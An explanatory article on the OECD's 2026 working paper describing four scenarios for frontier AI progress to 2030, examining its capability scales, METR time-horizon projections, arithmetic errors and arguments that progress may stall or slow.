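# The OECD's four scenarios for AI progress to 2030

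## The OECD study and the ideas it relies on

General-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text and software, answer questions in most academic subjects and increasingly carry out work on a computer with little supervision. Their abilities have grown quickly since about 2020, and governments planning schools, power grids or labour law have to make assumptions about how far that growth will continue. In February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based intergovernmental body of mostly high-income democracies, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. In it, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) described four courses that AI progress could take by 2030 and concluded that the evidence was too limited to rule out any of them.

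All four concern frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. How widely people use them is a separate matter.

- In Progress Stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025: quick at tasks that take a person hours, but unreliable and dependent on detailed prompting and review. The historical parallel is the passenger aircraft, whose speed climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.
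- In Progress Slows, gains continue at a lower rate, and AI becomes a useful assistant for well-scoped work of hours or days while people set the tasks and check the important decisions. Antibiotic discovery took this course after its "golden era" ended in the 1960s.
- In Progress Continues, the advance from 2025 to 2030 is as remarkable as the one from 2020 to 2025, and AI completes many professional tasks that would take a person a month, provided the work is purely digital. The parallel is Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power roughly every two years over five decades.
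- In Progress Accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work and keeps learning on the job, though robots still largely lag behind human workers. DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020, is the precedent.

The short names are Stalls, Slows, Continues and Accelerates. (In a few places the paper still has "Progress Halts" for the first.)

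The OECD's four accounts of 2030 are scenarios, which planners define as plausible, internally consistent accounts of the future used to test a plan. A forecast, by contrast, states what someone expects to happen, usually with a probability or a range. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, that counts against the forecaster. The study would not be wrong if 2030 looked nothing like its Slows scenario, because it doesn't predict that Slows will happen. *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, includes scenarios among the tools of foresight, along with horizon scanning, the systematic search for emerging threats and opportunities.

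The OECD's *Futures and foresight* recommends scenarios over forecasts on the grounds that forecasts project the future "in a linear way" and so cope badly with volatile conditions. This undersells forecasts, which can express wide uncertainty or a trend that changes pace. Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities for a narrower reason. They think the uncertainty about AI is too great for anyone to assign likelihoods accurately.

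### Who wrote the paper, and how

The OECD published the study on 3 February 2026 as No. 55 in the series OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty of the Strategic Foresight Unit drafted it with Kasumi Sugimoto, Luis Aranda and Karine Perset of the Division on AI and Emerging Digital Technologies. The sixth author is Rafał Kierzenkowski, the organisation's senior counsellor for strategic foresight.

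The study is a working paper, a category the OECD reserves for preliminary results and research in progress. Under the notice at the front, it should not be reported as the official view of the OECD, its member countries or the members of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative linked to the OECD. Delegations from nine countries, including Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, commented on it, which does not amount to endorsement. It would be wrong to write "the OECD predicts", because the views are the authors' own and the scenarios are not predictions.

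To build its scenarios, the OECD reviewed the research literature, interviewed experts and used foresight methods, including horizon scanning, driver mapping (identifying the forces that drive a development) and technology road mapping (laying out the steps a technology would have to go through). It also extended measured trends in AI performance to 2030, mainly to make the scenarios concrete and keep them coherent. Its information on AI capabilities stops in October 2025, so the study does not account for models released since.

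The nine interviewees were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University; Álvaro Soto; Fredrik Heintz; Gopal Ramchurn; Nick Jennings; Susan Leavy; and Jonas Sandbrink of the UK's AI Security Institute. Each was asked the same eight questions, including what peak performance they expected AI to reach reliably by 2030, what the best systems would still be unable to do, and when, if ever, AI with little or no human input would exceed people on most relevant capabilities.

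The panel of nine interviewees is small and rather uniform. Hobbs and colleagues chose them for their knowledge of computer science or robotics, which left out economists, energy specialists and chip manufacturers. The scenarios depend partly on investment, electricity and chips, and the study relies on published work for those subjects. No interviewee is listed as working for a company that builds frontier models. The interviews are good evidence that serious researchers hold very different views about 2030, but poor evidence of how common each view is.

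The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the draft scenarios, and the authors revised them in response. The group probably brought in a wider range of opinion, since the OECD says it sought members with differing positions in current AI debates. But it was hardly independent of the study. According to the *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023), the OECD set up the group and runs it in partnership with the Strategic Foresight Unit, which led the drafting. Russell, one of the interviewees, was also one of the group's three co-chairs in September 2023, according to an OECD meeting summary (2024).

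### What the authors ask of governments

The OECD study gives very little policy advice. Its conclusions contain one sentence of advice, which is that policymakers should take into account "the full range of possible AI trajectories" to 2030 in order to capture the benefits of AI and manage the effects of its progress, whether that progress continues or stalls. The executive summary is softer, with "could" in place of "should". An annex contains stronger language about the need to prepare for a wide range of scenarios, but that language reports what the interviewed experts said.

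The study doesn't support the sentence with a programme of measures. It doesn't list policies that would work in all four scenarios, set a budget or identify events that should prompt a change of course. The OECD's web page *AI's potential futures*, by contrast, summarises an earlier report with ten priority actions, including clear rules on liability, bans on harmful uses, risk management across a system's life and preparation of the workforce. Hobbs and colleagues meant their scenarios as a baseline for policy discussion and left it to others to turn them into decisions.

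### The version in the International AI Safety Report

The most prominent early use of the OECD paper was in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The report reviewed the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. A briefing of the same title by the think tank BISI dates the report's release to 3 February 2026, the day the OECD paper came out.

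The OECD says its study contributed "empirical foresight" to that assessment. The assessment mostly uses the study's narrative material. Bengio and colleagues reprint the four scenarios in condensed form, each with a description of 2030, a pathway and the historical parallel. They leave out the scores on the OECD's scales of AI ability, the estimated task lengths for 2030, the eight variants (such as a "forgetful" AI that reasons well but learns poorly) and the arguments for and against each scenario. They also add two labels that Hobbs and colleagues do not use, likening AI to "expert collaborators" in Continues and to "human-level remote workers" in Accelerates.

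The condensed pathways keep investment, computing power, data and algorithms but drop public attitudes and policy, an omission that matters more to a government than the missing tables. In the OECD paper, every scenario has possible causes besides technical ones. The public may embrace AI or grow wary of it, and policy may speed or slow development, deliberately or by accident. A minister who reads only the short version could conclude that a country has no influence over the pace of AI. Bengio and colleagues correct for this in their conclusion, where they write that the choices of developers, governments and communities will shape the trajectory.

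The report is also not an independent second opinion on the scenarios. Its chair, Bengio, was one of the nine OECD interviewees, and six of the others (Russell, Heintz, Jennings, Leavy, Ramchurn and Soto) are among its senior advisers. Hobbs and colleagues also thank members of its writing team for discussions and input. When a government summary such as *International AI safety report 2026*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, repeats that AI progress could slow, plateau or continue, that judgement comes from much the same group of people.

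### How developers train and test frontier models

The four scenarios differ largely in whether certain methods of building AI will continue to produce improvements. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. An algorithm sets the parameters during training. It repeatedly shows the model examples, compares the model's output with the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

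Compute is the computing power used to train a model or, later, to run it. Bengio and colleagues say the largest training runs probably use more than 10<sup>26</sup> basic arithmetic operations.

Most of a language model's general knowledge comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Good predictions can require other skills. For example, being able to calculate helps a model predict the last line of a worked calculation. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. According to Hobbs and colleagues, since 2010 the number of parameters in frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year, the training data 2.6-fold and the training compute more than fourfold. At fourfold a year, compute grows about a thousandfold in five years.

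Developers were willing to pay for this because of scaling laws, observed regularities that link a model's performance to its size, its data and its training compute. A common form is

error = E + a × C<sup>−b</sup>

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the removable part of the error by the same proportion. If b were 0.05, to take an illustrative value, the cut would be about 11%, and halving that part of the error would take roughly a million times more compute. The gains are predictable and they become very expensive.

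A scaling law is also only a pattern in past data. Theory partly explains it but does not guarantee that it will hold at untested sizes. The law predicts a technical measure of error, and customers do not buy lower error for its own sake. OpenAI withdrew its large model GPT-4.5 even though, as Bengio and colleagues note, it had improved in line with the scaling laws.

Better algorithms also drive AI progress. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

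Since 2024, much of the progress has come from reasoning training, in which a model works through problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code that must pass a test. Reinforcement learning, a method that rewards success, then makes the lines of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Some developers also reward correct intermediate steps. OpenAI's o1 series brought the approach to wide attention in 2024. Models trained this way write out their working before they answer, which uses more compute for each question.

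Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect with a riddle: what is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned? A model that answers immediately gives "a sugar cube", while a reasoning model goes through a pencil, a candle and coffee beans before giving the correct answer, coffee.

Reasoning training is limited by its need for answers that can be checked, which are plentiful in mathematics and programming but not in teaching or building design. Hobbs and colleagues judge that gains from reasoning training appear to carry over to other tasks less well than gains from pretraining did. Much of the difference between the Slows and Continues scenarios depends on whether that remains true.

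Researchers score and compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. In HumanEval, for example, a model writes short pieces of code and a program checks whether they run correctly. A benchmark becomes less useful once the best models all score near the maximum. Researchers assembled BIG-Bench Hard in 2022 from reasoning tasks on which language models had done badly, and within about three years the best models had reached that point.

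High scores can also be misleading. Test questions leak into training data, so a model may have memorised the answers, and developers have commercial reasons to tune their models to well-known tests. Most benchmarks also consist of short, clearly specified tasks that have one right answer and involve no interaction with other people, and few jobs are like that. Hobbs and colleagues accept benchmarks as the best quantitative evidence available, but they instead describe the AI of 2030 by its levels on nine OECD scales of human ability and by the length of the tasks it can finish.

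## How the study measures AI and projects it to 2030

Hobbs and colleagues use two largely unrelated measures. The first is a set of nine scales, called the AI Capability Indicators, which run from 1 to 5 and are scored with a large element of expert judgement. The second is task length, called the time horizon, which is based on test results and projected to 2030 with a few lines of arithmetic. Readers can check this arithmetic, and most but not all of it is correct.

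### The nine scales

According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts worked on the scales over five years. Another 25 researchers reviewed the result in late 2024. Formal tests of language and vision go back decades, but very few exist for creativity and social interaction, so the experts used their own judgement to fill those gaps.

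Level 1 covers things AI solved long ago, and at level 5 AI can do everything the human ability involves. The levels differ in the kind of task AI can do, as the OECD scale for handling objects shows. A level 1 robot moves cereal boxes from positions it has been taught. A level 2 robot picks toy blocks off a table and puts them in a container, a level 3 robot sets a table for a meal, and a level 4 robot unloads a dishwasher. A level 5 robot can help a person get dressed.

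The experts place AI at a level when it consistently and reliably shows most of the abilities described there. In November 2024 they placed it at level 2 or 3 on all nine scales. The narrow spread comes partly from how the scales were designed. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* explains that the lower levels cover steps AI had already taken and the upper levels cover those still to come, so current systems were bound to land near the middle. A score of 3 does not mean that AI is three-fifths of the way to human ability, and a rise from 2 to 3 need not be the same size as a rise from 4 to 5.

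Each of the nine scores records the best that AI of any kind can do, so together they also don't describe any one system. Creativity scored 3 because of AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google that found surprising strategies, while the OECD experts considered language models typical of level 2. Problem solving scored 2 because of older, rule-based programs that outperform people at planning logistics. Language models could take in problems stated in everyday words, a level 3 skill, but hallucinations (confident false statements) made them too unreliable for that level.

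Level 5 is usually described as "roughly human level", but the standard differs greatly between scales. In vision, it means seeing as well as people ordinarily do. In creativity, it means matching world-class creators, with an international bestseller among the examples, and the general population reaches only level 4. On the scale for metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own reasoning and know what one doesn't know, many people would find the level 2 example harder than the level 5 example. The level 2 example is doing a customer's weekly shopping on a limited budget, trading quality against price and replacing items that are out of stock. The level 5 example is finding a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse and e-mailing it to someone called Jason.

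The OECD published the scales in 2025 as a beta version and acknowledged most of these weaknesses, including the inconsistent human baselines. It planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, and the team repeated that plan in the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, writing that the ratings needed to reflect the systems of 2025. The update has apparently not appeared. In mid-2026 the project's web page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no new ratings. It did list a new application of the indicators, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a May working paper by the OECD (2026) that compares AI's abilities with the requirements of different occupations.

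### The scores for 2030

Hobbs and colleagues score each scenario on every scale. The scores for Stalls are the same as the November 2024 ratings, so one column shows both.

| Scale | What it covers | Late 2024, and 2030 in Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Understanding and producing speech and text | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | Reading social cues and responding to them | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
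| Problem solving | Reasoning through several steps | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | Producing new, valuable and surprising work | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | Checking one's own reasoning and confidence | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Acquiring, storing and retrieving information | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | Interpreting scenes in varied conditions | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
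| Physical manipulation | Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | Acting independently in physical surroundings | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

These scores are hypothetical and don't come from a formula. Hobbs and colleagues assumed that the abilities would keep improving at roughly their current rates relative to one another, so the two physical scales lag behind the others in every column. The eight variants relax that assumption. In the "digital-only" version of Continues, for instance, robots stay at level 2 and vision at level 3, while the other scores are unchanged.

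The Slows and Continues scenarios have the same scores for language and social interaction, so a chatbot becoming much better at conversation would be little evidence of which one was coming about. The larger differences are in problem solving and metacognition, where Continues gains two levels and Slows one, and in creativity, memory, vision and the physical abilities, where Slows gains less than a full level.

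The memory score is debatable. Level 4 on the OECD scale calls for systems that learn step by step from their interactions with the world. This is close to continual learning, in which a system gains lasting knowledge and skills from use after training has ended. In the Continues scenario, Hobbs and colleagues give level 4 to systems that lack fully flexible continual learning but approximate it with very large working memories, databases of key facts and frequent automated retraining. A stricter judge might leave the score at 3, which would make the scenario look more like its "forgetful" variant.

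A more serious weakness is that the baseline is out of date. The study's tables list each score's "change from 2025", but the starting ratings date from November 2024, when the experts had GPT-4o and a preview of OpenAI's first reasoning model to assess. The ratings therefore miss all of 2025's progress, including the gold-medal standard that the study's main text reports AI reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Stalls column thus combines a description of 2025's systems with ratings of earlier ones, and some of the gains in the other columns may already have happened by the time the study came out.

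### What a time horizon is

The second measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do without help. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs to do the task.

To measure it, METR assembles tasks in software and research that range from seconds to many hours of work. It times skilled people on them, or estimates the time where nobody has done the task under observation. An AI agent then attempts each task, usually several times. Success becomes less common as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results:

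probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)<sup>b</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as t increases, and H is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the fraction is one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes on software tasks and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. The 50% horizon means that GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 137 minutes. AI systems usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. METR's margin of error for the 50% horizon ran from about one hour to nearly five hours.

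The measure is useful for forecasting because, unlike a benchmark score, it has no upper limit in principle. In software, the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Judging the scenarios depends a good deal on how horizons have grown since the study and how reliable they are.

### Seven trends

Hobbs and colleagues took horizons and doubling times for seven kinds of task from a METR comparison and projected each horizon to mid-2030. The doubling time is how many months the horizon takes to double. The last three columns give the results as printed.

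| Task and benchmark | 50% horizon in 2025 (minutes) | Doubling time (months) | Stalls | Slows | Continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 741 | 2.5 | 1 day | over 1 month | 1 month |
| Competition maths (Mock AIME) | 119 | 2.9 | 3 hours | 17 days | over 1 month |
| Software (METR's tasks) | 137 | 7 | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days |
| Driving (Tesla FSD) | 93 | 20 | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |
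| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 1.8 | 4 | 3 minutes | 3 hours | over 1 month |
| Navigating websites (WebArena) | 2.5 | 5 | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days |
| Simulated robot arm (RLBench) | 1.8 | 6 | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days |

In Accelerates, every horizon passes one month except driving, which the study puts at one day.

The seven trends are not equally reliable. Software has by far the best data, and Hobbs and colleagues caution that the others depend on fewer measurements. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, so a horizon of more than 12 hours presumably comes from extending the fitted curve well beyond the time any question in the test takes. The driving figure measures how long Tesla's driver-assistance system goes before a human has to intervene, which is different from finishing a job.

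Short doubling times make the projections sensitive to small errors in the growth rate. In 2025, AI could manage computer tasks that take a person less than two minutes. In the Continues scenario, it can manage computer tasks that take a person over a month by 2030, and these become longer than the software tasks it can manage. If the doubling time were five months instead of four, the tasks AI could manage after 56 months would be about one-seventh as long.

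One entry in the table must be a mistake. For science questions, the study lists "1 month" under Continues but ">1 month" under Slows, although Continues is the faster scenario. If the science horizon doubled every 2.5 months, it would pass a month in little over a year, so both entries should probably read ">1 month".

The published baselines don't reproduce all the other entries either. Web navigation needs 13 doublings to grow from 2.5 minutes to the printed 14 days, which would take 65 months at the listed rate. To get there by mid-2030, the projection would have to start in early 2025, several months before the one for software. The table of baselines gives no starting dates.

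### The software case, step by step

The study plots the software trend, and its figures can be reproduced from a horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. The study's information cut-off, in October 2025, is about 56 months before mid-2030.

In the Stalls scenario, Hobbs and colleagues assume the horizon doubles once and then stops growing. Doubling 137 minutes gives 274 minutes, or 4 hours 34 minutes, which the study reports as 4 hours. It appears to round down to the whole hour, because it also reports the maths horizon of 3 hours 58 minutes as 3 hours.

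For Continues, the doubling time stays at seven months, so 56 months hold eight doublings. Eight doublings multiply the horizon by 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256:

137 × 256 = 35,072 minutes, or about 24.4 days

That matches the printed 24 days.

Slows and Accelerates need one more formula, because the doubling time changes as it goes. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

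T + Tr + Tr<sup>2</sup> + … + Tr<sup>n−1</sup> = T(1 − r<sup>n</sup>) / (1 − r) months

In the Slows scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, so r is 1.3. The first four doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months, and a fifth would take 20. About 4.7 doublings fit in by mid-2030, so the horizon grows roughly 25-fold to 3,500 minutes, or 2.4 days (the study gives 2 days). The eight doublings that occur by 2030 in the Continues scenario would take 167 months here, almost 14 years. This is a severe slowdown, with progress at about a third of its original pace by the fifth doubling.

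### Why the Accelerates curve turns vertical

In Accelerates each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which makes r equal to 0.9. With T at seven months, the formula becomes

7(1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>) / 0.1 = 70(1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>) months

0.9<sup>n</sup> stays above zero however large n gets, so the total never reaches 70 months. The first eight doublings take 40 months and the first 20 take about 61. The infinite number of doublings after that would all have to happen in the remaining eight and a half months. On a graph, the line bends upwards until it becomes vertical in the second half of 2031.

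No real quantity grows like that, and Hobbs and colleagues don't suggest that AI will. They stop every projection at a time horizon of one month because they consider the measure no longer useful beyond that length. In the Accelerates scenario, the software horizon reaches this limit after about 41 months, in the first half of 2029. If the projection continued to mid-2030, the horizon would be about ten years.

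Any constant percentage speed-up produces a vertical line, because it fits all future doublings into T / (1 − r) months. At 3% per doubling, the limit is 233 months, which falls in 2045. At 30%, it is 23 months, which falls in 2027. The date therefore depends heavily on the percentage chosen, but the study calls its 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and does not derive it from any data.

Hobbs and colleagues test how much the assumed speed-up between doublings affects the projection. They write that the Accelerates scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last. It could arrive in 2034 if each came 3% faster, and in 2037 with no speed-up.

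They do not state what counts as arrival. All three dates fit a threshold of about 20 doublings, as does 2030 for the main version with its 10% speed-up. Twenty doublings are roughly a millionfold increase, which would turn 137 minutes into about 270 years of human effort. The threshold can't be one month, because with a constant doubling time of seven months, the 50% horizon for software passes a month in 2030 and the 80% horizon by early 2032, years before 2037.

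If the authors got their dates this way, they used the measure far beyond the length at which they say it breaks down. The exercise is still useful for showing that a modest change in an assumption nobody can measure moves the date by a decade, but 2027, 2034 and 2037 are poor dates to put in a policy document.

### Two mistakes to avoid when quoting the figures

The annex gives GPT-5's software horizon as 217 minutes in the text and 137 in a table two pages later. The table is right, because doubling 217 minutes would give Stalls a horizon of more than seven hours instead of the printed four. Someone probably miscopied "2 h 17", which is 137 minutes, as "217". Anyone who looks up GPT-5 today may think 217 was correct, because METR has since revised its estimate to 214 minutes using a new set of tasks, but the similarity is a coincidence.

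The second problem affects how to interpret the task lengths in the scenarios. METR counts the hours a person spends working on a task. Hobbs and colleagues convert that time into 24-hour days and months of 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which includes nights and weekends. A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month, so the study's "month" is more than four months of full-time work.

The scenarios count days as 24 hours, not as working days. In Slows, the "2 days" of work that AI can handle by 2030 are about 58 hours, or more than seven eight-hour working days. In Continues, the 24 days are 585 hours, or three and a half months of full-time work. If the trend held, AI would reach one month of full-time work after about 43 months, in mid-2029.

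This makes the projected abilities look smaller than they are, while the choice of success rate makes them look larger. All the 2030 task lengths in the scenario descriptions are for 50% success, although in the Continues scenario AI completes month-long professional tasks "with high reliability". For software, Hobbs and colleagues also project the 80% horizon, which doubles at the same rate. Eight doublings from 26 minutes bring it to 111 hours, about two-thirds of a working month. They had no 80% data for the other six kinds of task, but they estimate that those horizons would be five to ten times shorter than the 50% horizons.

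## The case that progress stalls or slows

Besides giving scores and task lengths, Hobbs and colleagues describe in words what AI can do in 2030. Their two slower scenarios allow more change than the names suggest. In Stalls, companies spend the years to 2030 building the AI of 2025 into their products and making it easier to use. In Slows, AI in 2030 is markedly better than it was in 2025.

| | Stalls in 2030 | Slows in 2030 |
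|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Very broad, but false statements still make answers unreliable | Expert-level in any field, with only occasional false statements |
| Reasoning | Some university-level mathematics; weak on new or real-world problems | Researcher-level in mathematics and science, if the problem is well structured |
| Long tasks | Loses the thread | Stays coherent and corrects errors over hours or days of work |
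| Memory | Equivalent to keeping notes and snapshots | Picks out key facts and retrieves them, but struggles to learn new skills after release |
| Robots | Simple tasks in tightly controlled places | More complex tasks, still mostly in laboratories and warehouses |
| Dealing with people | Analyses social situations in text; people have to adapt to it | Fluent with one person, coherent in simple dealings with several |

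The two scenarios also differ in how much supervision the AI needs. In Stalls, someone has to guide and review each piece of work, whereas in Slows people set the task and check the important decisions but can otherwise leave the system to work alone.

The descriptions of reasoning have become outdated fastest. By July 2026, AI had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, found the result impressive. A plateau that began now would start well above "some university-level mathematics".

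### How the world gets there

In the Stalls scenario, existing methods for building frontier models reach fundamental limits soon after 2025, and nobody finds an innovation to match reasoning training or the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. In the Slows scenario, the same methods mature. Larger models and more reasoning training still help, but less than developers hoped, so investors see lower returns and put less money into the next round. A fall in investment, public caution or a change of policy could also trigger either outcome. Hobbs and colleagues add that progress could stall for technical reasons while money and public enthusiasm remain plentiful.

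The OECD's parallel for the Stalls scenario is the airliner, whose speed levelled off. Drag rises steeply as an aircraft nears the speed of sound, which made flying much faster than 500 knots impractical for passenger travel. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only a handful of routes could support it. The parallel therefore fits a plateau caused by cost as well as one caused by physics. Airliners also became safer and cheaper to run after their speed levelled off, and AI could too if its progress stalls.

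Antibiotics are the parallel for the scenario in which progress slows. Researchers found new drugs rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s, but then the search got harder because existing methods had already turned up the drugs that were easy to find. Neither historical parallel is evidence about AI, since it is just as easy to find a technology that kept improving for decades.

Each scenario has two variants, in which a few abilities depart from the main description:

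- **Narrow tool (Stalls).** Problem solving reaches level 3 instead of 2. AI gets better at coding, proving theorems or supporting medical diagnosis, but it can't chain tasks together towards a larger goal.
- **Simple agents (Stalls).** Metacognition reaches level 3 instead of 2, because developers train models to check their own progress. Agents run simple computer errands with acceptable reliability and do harder work in fields with rich training data, such as software.
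- **Simple robots (Slows).** Both physical scales reach level 3 instead of 2. Robots carry out tasks with several steps despite changes in lighting, weather or clutter.
- **Socially limited AI (Slows).** Social interaction stays at level 2 instead of reaching 3. AI responds well to a social problem set out in text, but it copes badly with groups, forgets relationships and loses its persona when someone tries to manipulate it.

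### Returns to scale diminish

One argument for a slowdown is that, under the scaling laws, each further gain takes a steep increase in resources. Ord calls this "quite bad scaling" in the interview *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has a more radical objection. In an older post, *An AI rumor you won’t want to miss*, he called the scaling laws "merely empirical generalizations" that held while fresh data and compute lasted.

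If the only obstacle is the cost of compute, progress can stay steady as long as developers keep multiplying their budgets, and it slows when they stop. If Marcus is right that the scaling laws themselves can fail, progress could slow even with unlimited money.

Marcus also argues that progress has become harder for users to see. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* summarises his point as being that the leap from GPT-1 to GPT-4 was obvious without any benchmark, while the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took careful measurement to detect. User rankings give this some support. People did not prefer GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 to an updated GPT-4o, even though OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's output. But both newer models scored substantially higher on a range of benchmarks, and some of the experts consulted by Hobbs and colleagues thought that many users had no work hard enough to reveal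 the difference.

A panel of 12 experts reached a related conclusion in November 2026 for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that the panel found too little new, high-quality data for scaling and that compute for frontier models is too expensive. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, rather than scaling, to drive the next phase of progress.

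Hobbs and colleagues reply that scaling will probably still bring some improvement, even if less than developers expect. This is a good objection to the Stalls scenario, but it is compatible with Slows.

### Reasoning training produces brittle skills

In the interview with Wiblin, Ord objects that reasoning training relies on answers a program can check, which most human work doesn't offer. To learn to run a profitable café by the same trial and error, an AI would first have to run 100,000 cafés at a loss.

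If the skills don't carry over, models will excel at mathematics and programming and improve much less at everything else, which is roughly the narrow-tool variant. Some researchers think the weakness is more basic. In their view, language models work mainly by memorising examples and filling in the gaps between them, so their vast knowledge hides poor reasoning until a task falls outside it. Hobbs and colleagues say this view is disputed, because other researchers have found signs that models form abstract concepts and reason with them.

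Even if skills don't carry over, developers can train each one separately. Hobbs and colleagues point to the large sums going into specialised training for reasoning, social interaction and work as an agent. The disagreement is then about cost. A company could build practice tasks for accountancy or contract law, but would find this much harder for a job that consists of small, unforeseen problems and gives no clear sign of success.

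A future in which AI's skills are brittle is also hard to place among the four scenarios. The software tasks that AI can finish might get longer as quickly as in the Continues scenario, while its social and physical abilities stay at the level of the Stalls scenario. Coding benchmarks alone would not show that lack of social and physical progress.

### Reasoning training loses its cheap growth

Even where reasoning training works well, it may become too expensive to expand. Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that developers' early gains from reinforcement learning (RL) had cost them very little, but that further gains would soon cost much more.

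He started from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. When the model used 100 times more compute to answer each question, its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI gave it 100 times more reasoning training, the score rose from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is roughly half the first, so raising the score from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times more training. Later results fitted this estimate. A 10,000-fold increase in reasoning training across o1 and its successor o3 raised the score on a similar test from about 26% to 88%.

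Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 increased pretraining compute about 100-fold. Earlier estimates suggest a model needs about 1,000 times more thinking compute for a similar gain. Reasoning training needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does, so its compute would have to grow about a millionfold.

Growth on that scale was affordable only because reasoning training started so small. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by about 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount. Once reasoning training matches pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining amount, which is 5.5 times as much compute. Ord estimated that a further millionfold increase from the level of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, would take five years of the world's electricity production.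 He thought there might be one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

Hobbs and colleagues expect a similar turning point. They estimate that compute for reasoning training is growing tenfold a year, which would use up the available training compute in about 2026. After that, compute for reasoning training could grow only as fast as total training compute, or about fourfold a year.

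Together, the two analyses give a rough estimate of the slowdown. On Ord's graphs, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score, so a fourfold increase adds about 60% as much (log 4 / log 10). The slowdown could be steeper, because o3 had ten times the reasoning training of o1 and came out only four months later. If that pace had been typical, the yearly gain from reasoning training would fall to about a fifth of its earlier level. Even then, reasoning training would keep improving models, as it does in the Slows scenario.

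The most direct reply to Ord is *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It calls Ord's framing useful but objects that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast and that the data on reasoning training are thin. The data are indeed thin, since Ord relied on a few charts from one company, and OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the original pair. Falling costs matter because Ord expects developers to rely increasingly on letting models think for longer, an expense that recurs with every use. If each step of thinking becomes much cheaper, developers can keep using this approach for longer than he suggests.

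### Easy discoveries run out

Better algorithms could compensate for slower growth in compute, unless they also become harder to find. AI has had several "winters", periods when progress stalled and funding fell sharply after early promise. Progress also depends partly on major advances, which come irregularly and can't be planned. The transformer alone accounts for more than a tenth of the gains in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

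The argument is stronger if finding new algorithms also depends on compute. One analysis cited by Hobbs and colleagues suggests that the most important recent innovations help large models a lot but small models little or not at all. If so, researchers would need compute-intensive experiments to recognise a good idea, and a shortage of compute would limit both the size of models and the number of discoveries. However, Hobbs and colleagues also cite an analysis which concludes that limits on compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

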